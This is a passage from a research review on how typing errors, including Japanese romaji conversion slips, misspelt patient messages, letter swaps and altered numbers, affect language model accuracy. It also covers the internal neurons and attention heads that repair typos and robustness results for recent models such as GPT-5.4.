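| Two letters change places before conversion | *sanak* becomes 三亜k (nonsense) | 56.2% |
| Wrong letter before conversion | *hango* for *tango* (word) becomes 派n後 (nonsense) | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | *sanka* becomes 酸化 (oxidation) | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | *tanh* becomes たｎｈ | 60.9% |
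| Wide letters or digits instead of ordinary ones | *AI* becomes ＡＩ | 61.0% |

Swaps and replacements, the two error types that also occur in English, did nearly all the harm, and conversion to Japanese script made them worse than they are in English. *Sanak* still looks like *sanka*, but its converted form, 三亜k, shares no characters with 参加. Edit distance between the converted texts is therefore a poor measure of the size of the typing error.

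Replacing words with homophones lowered scores by only 0.4 points on average. Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the rest of the question usually made the meaning clear. For example, one model still chose the right game console when the question contained "in original sin 2024" instead of "currently, in 2024". Zhu and colleagues found that homophones in English prompts also left Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy almost unchanged. However, the Japanese rule could only change words on a prepared list, so it may have left many important words unchanged.

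The simulated slips are also not fully realistic. The program could replace a consonant with any other consonant, including ones that weren't neighbours, and could swap letters that weren't next to each other. A real typist also sees the converted word before accepting it and would probably catch many of the nonsensical ones. Mibayashi and Ohshima point out that misspellings can also weaken automated text filters.

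People type Korean one letter, or jamo, at a time, and the computer combines the letters into syllable blocks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) studies typing errors in these individual letters.

### Misspelt messages from patients

People also ask language models about their health, where a wrong answer can do harm. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that should not affect medical advice, including typing errors, extra spaces, a change of gender and more dramatic language. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med, all of which are now several generations out of date.

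A program made the typing errors by randomly inserting or replacing letters at 3% of the positions in the text. That is about one error every six words, around three times the rate in hurried typed conversation. One message contained "pastV feWw days" and "somekthing". The errors were supposed to represent patients who have trouble with technology or limited English, but neither group is likely to type a capital letter in the middle of a word. Gourabathina and colleagues plan to use natural variations in future work.

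For each message, they recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get further resources, such as a test. Because the model's answers vary by chance, they also ran every unaltered message several times and subtracted the rate at which the advice changed without typing errors. After this subtraction, typing errors changed the advice about managing at home in 7.0% of cases, about seeing a clinician in 3.1% and about further resources in 0.9%.

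The evidence that typing errors lead to less care is weaker than the evidence that they make the advice less stable. The paper emphasizes the reduction in care for its nine changes as a group, but dramatic language and changes of gender contributed much more to it than typos did. Typos made models withdraw advice to see a clinician in a further 1.9% of cases. For home care, the corresponding increase of 1.0% was not statistically significant.

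Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis on 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exam questions, some of them rewritten as conversations. Typing errors lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on the format. Converting the text to lower case lowered it by 6.3 to 7.7 points, and swapping the patient's gender lowered it by 7.4 to 7.7. These very different changes had similar effects, so misspelling is unlikely to be the specific cause. The models may have seen some of these exam questions in training and therefore done worse on any altered version.

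*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared how models and clinicians responded to changes in gender and language style, and found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did. It didn't test misspellings. A similar comparison for them would help, since clinicians might well ignore them.

### How a model recovers the intended word

A language model that answers a misspelt prompt correctly must often have reconstructed the word from unfamiliar tokens or inferred its meaning from the context. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the network that do this. The network is a stack of layers, each containing neurons, which respond to particular patterns, and attention heads, which combine information from different tokens.

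In one study, researchers gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word being defined (*cygnet*). They used only definitions that a model answered correctly when there were no typos. They then used gradients to find the most important words in each definition and inserted a random letter or digit into them, producing "a youneg s5wan". The test therefore combines targeted and random perturbation.

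A neuron might react to *youneg* only because the tokenizer splits it into *you* and *neg*. To rule this out, Tsuji and colleagues also split the correct word into two tokens, *y* and *oung*. They scored each neuron by

Δ = activation with the typo − max(activation on clean text, activation on split text).

If a neuron's average activation is 0.8 with the typo, 0.2 on clean text and 0.5 on split text, Δ is 0.3. The researchers called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons" and switched them off. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

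| Model | Neurons switched off | Clean definitions | One typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | None | 100% | 86% |
| | Random | 98% | 87% |
| | Typo neurons | 84% | 73% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | None | 100% | 93% |
| | Random | 99% | 96% |
| | Typo neurons | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | None | 100% | 95% |
| | Random | 98% | 94% |
| | Typo neurons | 96% | 91% |

The chosen neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but they aren't specialised in typos. In the smallest model, switching them off lowered scores by 14 points more than switching off random neurons did, both on clean text and on text with typos. In the other two models, the extra loss was also the same, or nearly the same, on both kinds of text. Tsuji and colleagues accept that these neurons probably handle grammar and word forms in general. They also warn that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons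 that the typo has disrupted.

The positions of the typo neurons give some idea of how the models repair typos. Other research suggests that the earliest layers assemble tokens into words and the last layers turn the result back into tokens, both using mainly nearby text. Gemma 2 had many typo neurons in the early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in the last layers. All three families also had many in the middle layers, which draw on the wider context. In Gemma 2, more of the neurons in the early middle layers were active when the model got the right word despite the typo.

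The evidence for attention heads that specialise in typos is weaker. When the text contains a typo, some heads spread their attention more evenly over the prompt, which may mean they are using context from the whole sentence. But in the two larger Gemma models, switching off random heads did more harm than switching off the supposed typo heads.

Zhu and colleagues found that in longer reasoning problems, the fragments of misspelt words often received disproportionate attention, leaving less for the rest of the problem. But forcing the model to ignore the fragments made its answers worse, by as much as 31 points on mathematics, so the fragments evidently still carry useful information.

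They then ran misspelt problems through Llama-3.1-8B and restored parts of its internal state from its run on the correctly spelt versions. Restoring the embeddings of the correct tokens recovered 56% of the lost accuracy. Restoring only the attention pattern made accuracy worse, because the model then attended to the right positions, which still held the wrong tokens. Restoring both recovered 71%. Each result comes from only 100 problems, and in Qwen3.5-9B even restoring both gave no reliable improvement.

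### Errors that leave nothing to recover

An error does more harm when the rest of the prompt doesn't contain the same information. Zhu and colleagues examined 237 cases in which a model had solved the clean version of a mathematics problem. After random letter swaps in 10% of the words, the model answered wrongly in 77% of the cases where a swap hit a number and in 33% of the others. In their tests on problems containing an irrelevant sentence, misspelling the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 2.5 points for misspelling an equally long irrelevant part.

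If a typo changes *18* to *81*, a person would solve the new problem and give the same "wrong" answer as the model, so the altered text is not an adversarial example in the strict sense. A benchmark that counts such cases as failures overstates how badly models handle misspelt words. This is a good reason to leave numbers unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues did.

### The newest models tested

The most recent commercial model in these studies is OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in 2026. Zhu and colleagues tested it with and without its extended reasoning mode, using 100 questions from each of four collections. Two collections cover everyday knowledge, one contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and one contains mathematics problems. Random errors affected 10% of the words.

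| Model | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Keyboard slips doubled GPT-5.4's error rate even without extended reasoning, and it lost slightly more accuracy to them than the much older GPT-4o did. With extended reasoning, it lost even more. The difference between the two modes is about 23 answers out of 400, so part of it may be chance. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tested tool-using models on several kinds of noisy input, also found little connection between reasoning ability and robustness. It found that reasoning models often fail to filter out the noise and instead invent explanations that make it seem sensible. Its tests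 cover much more than typing errors, but the same problem could explain why extended reasoning didn't help GPT-5.4.

The exact size of these losses is uncertain. In Zhu and colleagues' main test, keyboard slips lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by 18 points and swaps lowered it by 28. In a separate experiment with the same model, task and error rate, keyboard slips lowered the score by 5 points and swaps by 1. That difference is too large to be chance, so the choice of questions or the wording of the prompt must matter a great deal. Changed numbers may also account for some of GPT-5.4's errors.

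Much of the other recent work uses old models. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) test twelve open models on questions with random typos, doubled letters and missing letters in up to half the words, but none of the models is newer than 2024. The newest models in Mibayashi and Ohshima's study are OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B and two Japanese versions of it. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 70.8% to 61.5% when the typist's program replaced letters before conversion.

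None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. They also didn't search for the most harmful errors against GPT-5.4, so the results for that model show how much random typing errors lower its accuracy, not how much a determined attacker could lower it with the same number of edits.
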